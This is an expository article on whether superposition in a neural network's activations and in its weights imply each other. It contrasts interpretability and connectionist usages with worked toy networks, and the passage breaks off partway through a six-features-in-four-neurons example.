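# Whether superposition in a neural network's activations and superposition in its weights imply each other

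## Weights, activations and the question of independence

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations, and training on examples adjusts the numbers, called weights, that govern those operations. Two groups of scholars use the word superposition for the way such a network packs many things into few parts, but they mean different parts. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, superposition usually means that the network's internal state at a given moment represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions. Philosophers of connectionism, the approach that models the mind as a network of simple units, usually mean that one set of weights stores many items at once, with each weight helping to store several. These may be separate facts about a network, so a network with one kind of superposition may not have the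 other. Determining whether either kind implies the other requires exact definitions of a few terms.

### What lasts and what does not

A layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed offset called a bias, and passes each result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a ReLU, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the input, W the weight matrix and b the bias. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call each output of the matrix step a neuron, and the value it takes on a given input its activation. Other researchers define the activation as the value after the nonlinearity. This difference can matter because a ReLU's output is never negative.

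Suppose a ReLU layer has two inputs, two neurons and no bias. The first neuron has weights 2 and −1, and the second has weights 1 and 1. On the input (1, 0), the activations are 2 and 1. On the input (0, 1), multiplying by the weights gives −1 and 1, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 1. The activations changed between the two inputs, but the four weights did not.

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay in place between inputs and while the network is switched off. Activations last for one input (in a language model, for one position in one text) before the next input replaces them, so an activation pattern describes only one context. While a language model is processing a sentence about tax law, any fact it can supply about Paris must therefore be stored in its weights. A research note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, calls weights the most natural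 "global" components of a network because a weight describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear.

### Features and what neurons respond to

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "there is a dog in the picture". This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a feature's activation to predict the presence of a concept and also to have a causal effect on what the network does about it.

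Most work on superposition also assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, which has d dimensions if the layer has d neurons. If "French" has direction w₁ and "legal text" has direction w₂, a French contract produces activations near f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, where f₁ and f₂ measure how strongly each feature is present. The evidence for this assumption is good but partial. Barez and colleagues cite the success of simple linear readouts as evidence for it, and several documented representations that no single direction captures as evidence against it.

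A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues again include a causal test in their definition of polysemanticity. Two distinct concepts must each strongly activate the neuron, and intervening on those activations must change the network's behaviour on both concepts, so a response that later layers ignore would not count.

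Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic or monosemantic depends on which features one has listed. If its activation is the sum of two properties, it is polysemantic for an observer who lists the two properties and monosemantic for an observer who lists their sum. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear also depends on what one takes the features to be. Every judgment that something is or isn't superposed depends on the list in the same way, so people who disagree about whether one kind of superposition can occur without the other can turn out to disagree only about which features to list.

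### Three features in two dimensions

Activation superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to illustrate the case of three features in two neurons. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), which are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The absolute value of the dot product of two unit vectors measures their overlap, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here every pair has dot product −0.5, so the overlap is 0.5. No arrangement of three directions in a plane has a smaller maximum overlap. This follows from the Welch bound, under which the largest overlap among n unit vectors in d dimensions is at least √((n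 − d)/(d(n − 1))), or 1/2 for three vectors in two dimensions. The bound can be much lower in larger spaces. It is about 0.03 for 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions.

Taking the dot product of the activations with a feature's direction and then applying a ReLU reads that feature back. If only red is present, at strength 1, the dot product is 1 for red and −0.5 each for green and blue. The −0.5 values are interference, a false signal that arises because the directions overlap. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the layer has represented one of three features in two dimensions without error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that this works at any strength, provided the features never take negative values and only one is active.

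The readout becomes inaccurate when features are present together. If red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 and blue as zero, so the readout identifies the right pair but halves their strength. If green is present at only 0.4 alongside a full red, its readout is 0.4 − 0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activations are zero, so no readout can distinguish this mixture from the absence of all three colours. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3). They also show that if at most two of the three colours are ever present together, each point in the plane corresponds to a single mixture. Recovering that mixture exactly, however, takes a more sophisticated procedure than one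 ReLU per feature.

The arrangement is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each of the three features occurs on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 2.9% of inputs contain exactly one feature, and the layer handles these perfectly. About 0.03% contain two or more, so the layer makes mistakes on roughly one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any feature. The arrangement lets the layer represent a third feature that two dimensions could not otherwise hold. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that adopted such arrangements when features were sparse and dropped the less important features when they were not.

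The ReLU is as necessary as the sparsity. Shi and colleagues analyze an even smaller case, in which one feature raises a single neuron's value and another lowers it. Each feature is present with probability p and otherwise absent. A ReLU readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 1%. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. A feature may therefore be present even when a linear test fails to find it.

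### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is often used to explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose a network has two features and two neurons. If each feature has its own neuron, the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons are now polysemantic, because the first rises with one feature and falls with the other, and the second rises with either. There is still no superposition, since the two features occupy two dimensions at right angles and rotating back recovers both without loss. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, whereas the dot products between feature directions stay the same under any rotation.

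In some parts of a network, such a rotation need not change the network's behavior. One example is the residual stream of a transformer, the standard design for language models. The residual stream is a running total that each block of the network reads from and adds to, and no operation there singles out individual axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could apply a random invertible transformation to word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input, and apply its inverse to the weights that follow, and the network would behave identically. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) concludes that one should therefore expect polysemanticity in such a space even if nothing is superposed.

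When a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes matter. Activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, and directions without negative entries are orthogonal only if they share no neurons, so features that share a neuron cannot be orthogonal. Polysemantic neurons are still possible without more features than neurons. For example, if two features have the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), both neurons respond to both features, but a linear map can separate the features perfectly.

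Whether this last layer is "in superposition" depends on the definition. Shi and colleagues, following an earlier formulation by Prieto and colleagues, require that the directions overlap and that some decoder recover the features. The layer meets both conditions. They use a separate measure for the number of recoverable features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as having "more features than dimensions". The layer has two of each, so it has no activation superposition under this definition. Their definition is better for asking what activation superposition entails, because it covers only cases where overlap is unavoidable and excludes overlap that a change of coordinates would remove.

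Activation superposition does imply polysemantic neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature moves at least one neuron, then at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, so Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis still to be established, regardless of how many polysemantic neurons researchers report.

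In these small examples the feature directions are known in advance, but in a trained network researchers have to estimate them. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a much larger set. Barez and colleagues caution that such methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding many of these features does not prove that the layer represented them in superposition.

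Estimated features can also be used to describe the weights. The virtual weight between two features is their effective connection, found by multiplying the weight matrices between them, as Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) do in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. When the three colours are written into two dimensions and read out along the same directions, the virtual weight is 1 from each colour to itself and −0.5 from each colour to each of the others.

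### Logical independence

Two conditions are logically independent when all four combinations of their presence and absence are possible. Activation superposition and polysemanticity are not independent, because a layer cannot have activation superposition while every neuron is monosemantic. The other three combinations are possible: a layer can have both, neither, or polysemantic neurons without activation superposition.

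Showing that the two kinds of superposition are logically independent requires four example networks: one with both kinds, one with neither, and one with each kind alone. These examples can be contrived, so a network with handwritten weights that no training run would ever produce counts as much as a commercial language model. But the result depends on which networks count as possible. A combination that is possible in networks of unlimited size may be impossible once the number of neurons, the precision of the weights or the task is fixed, so a claim of independence should say which of these it holds fixed.

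Logical independence does not rule out correlation in trained networks. Adult height and weight are logically independent, since some tall people are light and some short people are heavy, but they are strongly correlated. Similarly, neither kind of superposition might entail the other, yet training could still produce them together almost every time. A lack of correlation, however, would imply logical independence if each kind of superposition occurred in some trained networks and not in others, because all four combinations would then have to occur. Lack of correlation is therefore the stronger claim, and supporting it requires a survey of trained networks. Correlation is also more useful to know about for someone who wants to infer the state of a real model's weights from its activations.

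On the weight side, the condition to set against activation superposition is shared storage, the connectionist sense in which the same weights each help to store several items, an item being an association, a proposition or a small computation. Weights of this kind are entangled: altering one of them disturbs several items. Weights are separable if one can sort them into groups that each serve a single item, so that deleting a group removes that item and leaves the others intact. (Olah and colleagues use "weight superposition" more narrowly, for the compression of the weights between features that are themselves superposed, and on that usage part of the answer comes with the definition.)

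Independence then depends on whether two cases can occur. In the first, entangled weights compute monosemantic activations. Each neuron responds to a single feature, so the layer has no activation superposition, but every weight feeding it is shared between items. In the second, separable weights produce polysemantic activations, so the neurons respond to mixtures of features although each weight serves only one item. A rotated pair of features would fit this second description. To be a counterexample to the claim that activation superposition implies shared storage, the layer must also represent more features than it has dimensions.

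## How connectionists and interpretability researchers have used the word

The connectionist usage is about three decades older than the one in interpretability. It is central to the philosopher Tim van Gelder's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989). Researchers at the time claimed to find distributed representations in many places and described them in many different ways. Van Gelder argued that the genuine cases share an essence, which he named semantic superposition and defined as "multiple contents represented over the same space". On his account, a single point in a distributed scheme's space of possible representations stands for many contents at once.

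### One definition for weights and activity

Van Gelder's definition fits both weights and activations, though it mentions neither. A complete setting of a network's weights is one point in a space with one dimension per weight, and an activity pattern is one point in a space with one dimension per unit. The thesis places knowledge in synaptic strengths as well as in neural activations.

*Local versus Distributed Representations*, part of a LibreTexts open textbook, quotes and discusses a 1991 chapter in which van Gelder described superposition in both activity and weights. Two contents are superposed if the same resources represent both. The resources may be units, with "different items stored as patterns of activity over the same set of units", or connections, with "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights", which is shared storage. Because the definition joins the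 two cases with "or", a network can satisfy it through its weights, its activity or both.

Superposition was meant to be a stricter notion of distribution, because weaker ones had failed to separate connectionist models from classical models, which store knowledge as symbols. One weaker notion requires only that many units represent each item. A mental image meets that requirement because it extends over a large patch of cortex, but it would be odd to call it distributed in the connectionist sense. LibreTexts objects that superposition also occurs in classical models, because a semantic network (a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links) can use one "has fur" node for both dogs and cats. The objection is fair, and it shows why one has to specify which resource is superposed. The two animals share a node, but each has its own link to it, and deleting the dog's link leaves the cat's intact.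 By van Gelder's definition, the nodes are superposed but the links are not.

Superposition also comes in degrees, depending on how many contents a resource represents. A standard example is the Hopfield network, in which every unit connects to every other and each memory is an activity pattern that the network settles into. The same weights store all the memories, which limits how many the network can hold. LibreTexts puts the limit at around 0.18N memories for N units.

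Van Gelder later became less sure of this approach. In *Distributed vs. local representation* he still describes it as standard for one set of weights in a feedforward network to represent many associations between input and output. But he allows that defining distribution by how items map onto resources "may be misguided", and that its essence could be some other property. His doubt is about what makes a representation distributed, so shared storage remains a usable description of a network's weights even if he was wrong to build a theory of distribution on it.

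### Network A

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a small network to illustrate shared storage. Their Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It has 73 adjustable numbers, made up of 64 weights into the hidden units, four into the output unit and five biases. The training set contained 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fleas", each coded as a string of values on the input units. They trained the network by backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts weights and biases to reduce the error in the output, until the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

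They describe the resulting information as "stored holistically and distributed throughout the network". They write that any particular weight, unit or bias will help to encode information about many different propositions. In a semantic network, by contrast, one can point to the part that holds a given proposition and erase it. They argue from this contrast that beliefs, as common sense conceives of them, would not exist if human memory worked like Network A.

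Some of the sharing follows from the wiring alone. The four weights into the output unit and all five biases take part in every judgment the network makes, and an input weight takes part whenever its input unit is nonzero. But a weight can take part in a computation without helping to store its result, since it could be so small that removing it would change no judgment. Showing that the weights also share in storage would require altering them one at a time and counting how many propositions each change affects.

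How many items the network stores is also unclear. Network A output "true" for "Cats have legs" and "false" for "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. Either it stores more than 16 propositions, or it stores something more general from which these outputs follow. So the list of items, like the list of features, is partly the observer's choice.

We cannot tell from the shared storage in these weights whether the hidden layer has activation superposition. Storing 16 propositions with four hidden units does not require it, because only one proposition is present at a time. The hidden layer only has to represent one feature for the output unit, whether that proposition is true or false. Ramsey and colleagues hold that the individual hidden units have no comfortable symbolic interpretation, so there is no agreed list of features to count.

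### Storage that further training can disturb

Andy Clark, another philosopher, treated shared storage as what sets connectionism apart. In *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), a reply to a critique by Marinov, he conceded that classical systems can also break concepts down into microfeatures, and that some, such as the decision-tree learner ID3, learn statistically from examples. He also conceded that a classical system and a connectionist one may compute the same function from inputs to outputs. He located the difference in how each represents what it has learned, and he expected it to show during learning, or when the system later trains on a new task or on several tasks at once.

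One practical test of shared storage is to add a new item. Teaching Network A a seventeenth proposition means adjusting numbers that already store the other sixteen, while a semantic network can just gain a link. Sutton (1994), in *Darwin-L Message Log 6:91*, a query to an academic discussion list, called the risk to the earlier propositions catastrophic interference. He also noticed that the word "superposition" had changed meaning since it was borrowed from physics and mathematics, where some definitions require superposed items to keep their identity in the mixture. For example, two ripples on a pond add where they meet and then travel on unaltered. Connectionists applied the word to storage in which a new memory can ruin an old one.

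How much shared items interfere with each other depends on the network's design. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored multiple models in a single set of parameters and retrieved them individually. Each model could be trained for thousands of steps without significantly interfering with the others. This is shared storage on van Gelder's definition, with whole models as the items, yet it largely avoids the disturbance used as evidence of sharing in Clark's test. So although disturbance of old items during retraining is evidence that weights are shared, its absence does not show that each item has its own weights.

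Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement "model level" superposition and suggest that it can be seen as feature superposition for highly correlated sets of features. This is a rare attempt to connect the two usages, but they make it as a remark in a survey of related work and give no derivation.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) instead uses different names for the two kinds of superposition. It studies networks that learn several arithmetic tasks at once and that grok, meaning they generalize suddenly, long after fitting their training data. It uses "parameter-space superposition" for several related phenomena, one of which is that the same weight matrices encode multiple circuits. The paper calls this distinct from the activation-space superposition of interpretability research. The separate names do not establish that the two are independent, and the paper presents its findings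 as complementary to the work on activations.

### Items that are active together

Connectionists used the word for activity as well, in a sense that has little to do with storage. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) traces a formal version to a 1990 paper by Paul Smolensky. A network represents conjunction by superposition if its representation of two things together is the sum of its representations of each:

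Ψ(p and q) = Ψ(p) + Ψ(q)

Here Ψ is the function that assigns an activity pattern to whatever the network represents. If the input shows an elephant next to a pink ball, the network's activity should be close to the elephant pattern plus the pink-ball pattern.

Adding patterns loses information about which items were paired. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, blue, triangle and square. A red triangle beside a blue square switches on all four units, and so does a blue triangle beside a red square. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) cites von der Malsburg's 1986 work for this problem, known as the superposition catastrophe. In the survey's own example, "a" and "b" are activated together, and then "b" and "c". Once all three are active, it is impossible to tell from the activity which pairs were present.

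The usual remedy is to bind items together before adding them. Smolensky's method represents "red triangle" by the tensor product of the two patterns, a grid whose entries are every colour value multiplied by every shape value. With red as (1, 0), blue as (0, 1), triangle as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), the two scenes become different grids:

red triangle + blue square = [1 0; 0 1]

blue triangle + red square = [0 1; 1 0]

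The semicolon separates the rows. The disadvantage is that four colours and four shapes need a grid of 16 numbers, when eight separate units would otherwise be enough.

The catastrophe can occur when every feature has a neuron of its own, as in the example, which has four features and four units. Adding neurons of the same kind would not help. Elhage and colleagues set the problem aside for this reason. They treat a red triangle next to a blue square as just four features occurring together, and the interference they study arises because features share too few dimensions.

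Later engineering work kept the additive sense. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) studies schemes in which one vector represents a set or sequence of symbols. If the vector has enough dimensions, a decoder can retrieve the symbols individually, but crosstalk between them limits how many it can retrieve accurately. *MIMONets* (2023) applies the idea to whole inputs. The system multiplies each input by its own key, adds the results, passes the sum through the network once and then separates the outputs with matching keys. If two of the inputs are identical, the network produces two slightly different predictions of the same answer, which can raise accuracy but reduces throughput.

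*MIMONets* calls this "computation in superposition". Interpretability researchers use nearly the same phrase differently. Elhage and colleagues use it for circuits, such as one that computes the absolute value, that operate on features packed into too few neurons for each to have its own.

Interpretability researchers have also used the additive sense. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) presents superposition as the idea that representations of concepts combine additively, and formally defines it by how a set of concepts jointly determines the activations. A two-dimensional layer with two features at right angles satisfies the additive idea, although it has no more features than dimensions. *From superposition to sparse codes* cites van Gelder, Arora and Elhage together for a single superposition principle, that a combined concept is roughly the sum of its parts.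 Van Gelder's definition requires shared resources and does not mention addition, so the joint citation hides a difference in what the word means.

### More features than neurons

Elhage and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues on word embeddings as the earliest reference they knew of to superposition in artificial networks. Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector for an ambiguous word may be a superposition of vectors for its separate meanings. For "bank", this would be a river vector plus a money vector. Embeddings make it hard to keep weights and activations apart, because the vector is stored as a row of weights and becomes the network's activation at its input whenever the word appears.

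By 2022 "superposition" had come to mean, more strictly, representing more features than there are dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) uses the word this way in describing a search for features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

This sense is nearly the opposite of the additive one. Adding patterns matters only when several items are active together, whereas packing extra features into a layer works best when they are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues note that a network that represents one item at a time can tolerate an extreme degree of superposition. A layer in such a network may never contain a sum of two features.

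Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, returned to the connectionist vocabulary a year later in *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023). He argues that people use "distributed representation" for two separate strategies, composition and superposition. He borrows a set of examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 compared ways for neurons to represent the 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes.

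- A local code gives each combination its own neuron and needs 16 neurons.
- A compositional code has four neurons for colours and four for shapes, eight in all, and a green square activates one of each.
- A dense code uses four neurons that are each on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 patterns, one for each combination.

Thorpe ordered such codes from local to distributed, but Olah sees the compositional code and the dense code as different in kind. The compositional code has eight features and eight neurons, so it has no superposition in his sense. In the dense code, each of the 16 combinations is a separate feature, and four neurons represent all 16, which he calls maximal superposition.

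The codes also differ in what a later neuron can detect by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. It can pick out any set of combinations from the local code, for example black circles and white triangles without black triangles or white circles. It cannot do this from the compositional code, and it cannot even pick out most single colours from the dense code.

The more freely features can combine, the less room a code has for superposition. If n binary features can occur in any combination, the code needs 2ⁿ distinct patterns, so m binary neurons can represent at most m features. If the features never combine, the same neurons can represent up to 2ᵐ features, although retrieving them requires a nonlinear step. Four neurons can therefore represent four freely combining features or 16 mutually exclusive ones. Intermediate codes are possible when combinations are rare. In Thorpe's "semi-distributed"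 code, two neurons jointly signal green and two others jointly signal square, so the colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another.

Olah's distinction shows how differently the two traditions had come to use the word. By van Gelder's definition, the compositional code is superposed to some degree, because the "red" neuron helps to represent four different objects. Olah says the code has no superposition. The two claims are compatible because the first is about how the code represents whole objects, and the second is about how it represents colours and shapes.

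The two definitions also differ in a deeper way, since they give different results for a pair of features rotated across two neurons even when both use the same list. The same neurons represent both features, so the pair is superposed for van Gelder but not for Elhage and colleagues. Applied to activity, van Gelder's definition is closer to what interpretability researchers call polysemanticity.

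Superposition in the newer sense also does not require each feature to be spread over several neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that one neuron can represent several features that no other neuron represents. Van Gelder treated superposition as the essence of distribution, but in the newer usage each can occur without the other.

### From superposed features to superposed weights

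The same group at Anthropic then brought the word back to weights. Olah wrote a short note headed "Weight Superposition" for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of preliminary results. The term seems to have begun there. An index of the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the team publishes, lists no earlier update, and in 2025 Olah and colleagues referred to "our original update about weight superposition", which fits this note.

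Olah's starting point was that feature superposition does not explain what a network can compute. Suppose two successive layers each represent more features than they have dimensions. Ideal weights would connect each feature in one layer directly to each feature in the next, as if every feature had its own neuron. The actual weight matrix is smaller, so the ideal weights have to fit into it. If both layers represent red, green and blue in two dimensions, there are nine ideal weights and only four actual ones.

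Olah proposed that the actual weight matrix is approximately a sum of matrices, one for each ideal weight, each formed from the directions of that weight's source and target features. The interference between two ideal weights is then the dot product of their source directions multiplied by the dot product of their target directions. The directions of any two of the three colours have a dot product of −0.5, so the interference between the red-to-red and green-to-green weights is (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Red-to-red and red-to-green have the same source, so their interference is 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. Olah remarked that interference between weights can be helpful, whereas interference between features always seemed harmful.

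Adding the features' contributions to a weight turned out to be too simple. Olah and colleagues later described a network that has to double two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 does this, but adding the two contributions would give a weight of 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4, twice the right value. They now suspect that the combination may sometimes be closer to a maximum than a sum.

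That single weight also meets the connectionist definition of shared storage, since it serves two small computations. Weight superposition in Anthropic's sense presupposes superposed features, and its sign is the presence of interference weights, which are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the term in the same way. Shared storage requires neither superposed features nor harmful connections. For example, each of Network A's weights could serve all 16 propositions without any of them being an interference weight. The claim that virtual weights between superposed features must interfere is mathematical and doesn't depend on the choice of term.

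The May 2023 update also applies the word to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Anthropic trained small models on patterns in which an earlier word and the current one together predict the next. When the data contained more incompatible patterns than the model had heads, each pattern was spread over at least two heads. This is van Gelder's idea of many contents sharing the same resources, which here are attention heads.

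### Four senses

| Sense | What is superposed | Over what resource | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | Associations, propositions or whole models | One set of weights | Van Gelder in *Distributed Representation*; Clark in *Superpositional connectionism*; Cheung and colleagues; Ramsey and colleagues, as "holistic" storage |
| Summed active items | Items present at the same time | One activity pattern | Smolensky; Frady and colleagues; *MIMONets*; *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* |
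| More features than dimensions | All the features a layer can represent, active or not | The dimensions of one layer | Elhage and colleagues; Olah; Templeton and colleagues |
| Interference among virtual weights | Ideal weights between superposed features | The smaller matrices of actual weights | Anthropic; Olah and colleagues; *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* |

Someone might say of a Hopfield network with 100 units, "This network holds ten memories in superposition." Each memory is a pattern of 100 values, all +1 or −1, and in this example the ten patterns are at right angles to one another. The usual storage rule sets the weight between each pair of units by multiplying their two values in each memory, adding up the ten products and dividing by 100. This gives 4,950 weights.

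The sentence is true as a claim about shared storage. Every weight is the sum of ten terms, one from each memory. A nonzero weight has the same sign as most of its terms, so it supports at least six of the memories and works against the rest.

The sentence is false if read as a claim about summed active items. When the network has recalled a memory, its activity is that one pattern and includes none of the other nine.

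The claim is also false if superposition means having more features than dimensions. If each memory counts as a feature, the layer has ten features in 100 dimensions, with room for 90 more at right angles. There are also no interference weights between the memories, because passing one memory through the weights returns the same pattern at 0.9 of its strength, and that pattern does not overlap with the others.

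Storing more memories would not make the sentence true in the third sense. By the textbook's estimate, the network can store about 18 memories, so recall would fail long before the memories outnumbered the units.

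## Constructed networks that show all four combinations

Four small networks show that activation superposition and shared storage are logically independent. All four are illustrations with handwritten weights, though some simplify constructions that researchers have analysed.

| Network | Activation superposition | Shared storage |
|---|---|---|
| A memory for two fruits | No | Yes |
| Six features in four neurons | Yes | No |
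| One unit per feature | No | No |
| Copying between two packed layers | Yes | Yes |

### A memory for two fruits

The fruit memory has four input units, which stand for round, red, small and smooth, and four output units, which stand for edible, juicy, spicy and crunchy. A unit is +1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter that shares its title with Olah's later note, call such properties microfeatures. The network has to store two associations:

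cherry: x₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1) → y₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)

walnut: x₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) → y₂ = (1, −1, −1, 1)

A cherry has all four visible properties and is edible and juicy, while a walnut is round and small, and is edible and crunchy.

The storage rule is the one from the Hopfield example, except that each product multiplies an output value by an input value and the divisor is 4, the number of input units. *Learning in PDP Models*, a textbook chapter on such memories, calls it the Hebb rule. It strengthens a connection when the units at its two ends are active together. The fruit memory's weights are

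M = ¼(y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ)

| | round | red | small | smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edible | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| juicy | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| spicy | −½ | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| crunchy | 0 | −½ | 0 | −½ |

Each output unit sums its inputs times its weights, and this recalls both the cherry and the walnut exactly. For a cherry, edible and juicy are both ½ + ½ = 1, while spicy and crunchy are both −1. For a walnut, edible is 1, juicy is −½ − ½ = −1, spicy is −1 and crunchy is ½ + ½ = 1.

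This network has no activation superposition. Each layer represents four microfeatures in four dimensions, and every unit is monosemantic because it stands for one of them. But the cherry and the walnut share all 16 weights, and each weight is the sum of a ±¼ contribution from each fruit. Halving the weight from round to edible would weaken the "edible" response to both fruits.

Eight of the weights are zero because the two fruits' contributions cancel. For example, the cherry is red and edible, which adds ¼ to the weight from red to edible, while the walnut is edible but not red, which subtracts ¼. A sparse weight matrix can still store several items in the same weights, so the zeros don't show that each fruit has its own connections.

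The memory also produces outputs for fruits it never stored. *Learning in PDP Models* shows that the output is a blend of the stored outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. A fruit that is round, red and small but not smooth is halfway between the two stored fruits and produces (1, 0, −1, 0), which means edible and not spicy, with zeros for juicy and crunchy. An input at right angles to both stored inputs, such as (1, 1, −1, −1), produces zero on every output unit.

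### Deleting the walnut

Subtracting ¼y₂x₂ᵀ from the weights deletes the walnut exactly and leaves ¼y₁x₁ᵀ, which has ¼ in every entry of its top two rows and −¼ in every entry of its bottom two. A cherry still produces y₁ at full strength, and a walnut now produces all zeros. The deletion increases the number of nonzero weights in the memory from eight to 16.

Silencing the walnut while keeping the cherry requires changing weights that are currently zero, so removing weights cannot achieve it. The edible unit has nonzero weights only from round and small. The two fruits have the same values for both properties, so any change to those weights affects the unit's response to each fruit equally. The juicy unit has nonzero weights only from red and smooth, on which the fruits are opposites, so its response to a walnut is minus its response to a cherry, whatever those weights are. The other two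 output units follow the same patterns. The zeros are part of what the memory stores, even though removing a zero weight changes nothing.

"Separable" can therefore describe either the weights or the items. The weights of the fruit memory are not separable, because they cannot be divided into a separate group for each fruit. Shared storage rules out separable weights but still allows separable items, and in this memory one can remove either fruit and leave the other intact.

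Ramsey and colleagues contrasted their network with semantic networks, where one can erase a single proposition. One can also delete the walnut from the fruit memory and leave the cherry intact, but doing so alters every weight. Ramsey and colleagues also considered a word processor that scatters the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where an expert could still erase that sentence by altering the right addresses. The fruit memory differs because none of its connections belongs to one fruit. They conceded that a hidden discrete encoding in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but held that critics had to show one was likely. The fruit memory shows that shared weights can permit exact deletion, but it is a simpler network than theirs, with no hidden layer.

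The deletion is this clean because x₁ and x₂ are at right angles. Suppose the second fruit were instead a freeze-dried cherry, which is round, red and small but wrinkled, so its input is (1, 1, 1, −1). It is crunchy and not juicy, so it has the walnut's outputs. The similarity between its input and the fresh cherry's is ½, so under the Hebb rule a fresh cherry now produces y₁ + ½y₂ = (1.5, 0.5, −1.5, −0.5). All four signs are correct but the strengths are not. *Learning in PDP Models* calls this contamination cross-talk. Subtracting the freeze-dried cherry's contribution corrects the response to fresh cherries, but a freeze-dried cherry then produces ½y₁, which weakly indicates that it is juicy.

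Whether that leftover response is a fault depends on what the memory is for. Hinton and colleagues point out that orthogonal patterns prevent interference altogether but also prevent generalisation from one item to similar ones. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, for example, you will probably raise your estimate that gorillas do, but a memory that stores its items as orthogonal patterns cannot make that inference.

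Exact deletion is still possible when the inputs overlap, provided the weights already recall both items exactly. The delta rule, which adjusts each weight in proportion to the output error, finds such weights whenever they exist. For the two cherries, one solution is y₁uᵀ + y₂vᵀ, with u = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2) and v = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, −1/2). The vector v gives 1 on the freeze-dried cherry and 0 on the fresh one, and u does the reverse. Subtracting y₂vᵀ therefore removes the freeze-dried cherry and leaves the fresh one unchanged. But v depends on both inputs, so this deletion requires knowing what else is in the memory, whereas with orthogonal inputs it is enough to know the item being deleted.

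This method can also handle only a limited number of items. *Learning in PDP Models* states the limit as a requirement of linear independence, meaning that one can attach an arbitrary output to a new input without ruining the old associations only if the new input is not a weighted sum of the old ones. Four input units therefore allow at most four arbitrary associations. Under a different storage rule, exact deletion can become impossible with far fewer items. If each weight recorded only whether any item used the connection, as 1 or 0, a weight of 1 would not show how many items had set it, so no one could tell from the weights which of them to clear when deleting an item.

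### Six features in four neurons

For the opposite combination, take six features and four neurons, and write each feature to a different pair of neurons. Four neurons form exactly six pairs, and each neuron belongs to three of them, so every neuron is polysemantic. Each feature can take the name of its pair. The feature {1,2} adds 1 to neurons 1 and 2 when it is present and adds nothing when it is absent. If h₁ to h₄ are the four activations, an output unit reads the feature {a,b} by computing

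ReLU(hₐ + h_b − 1)

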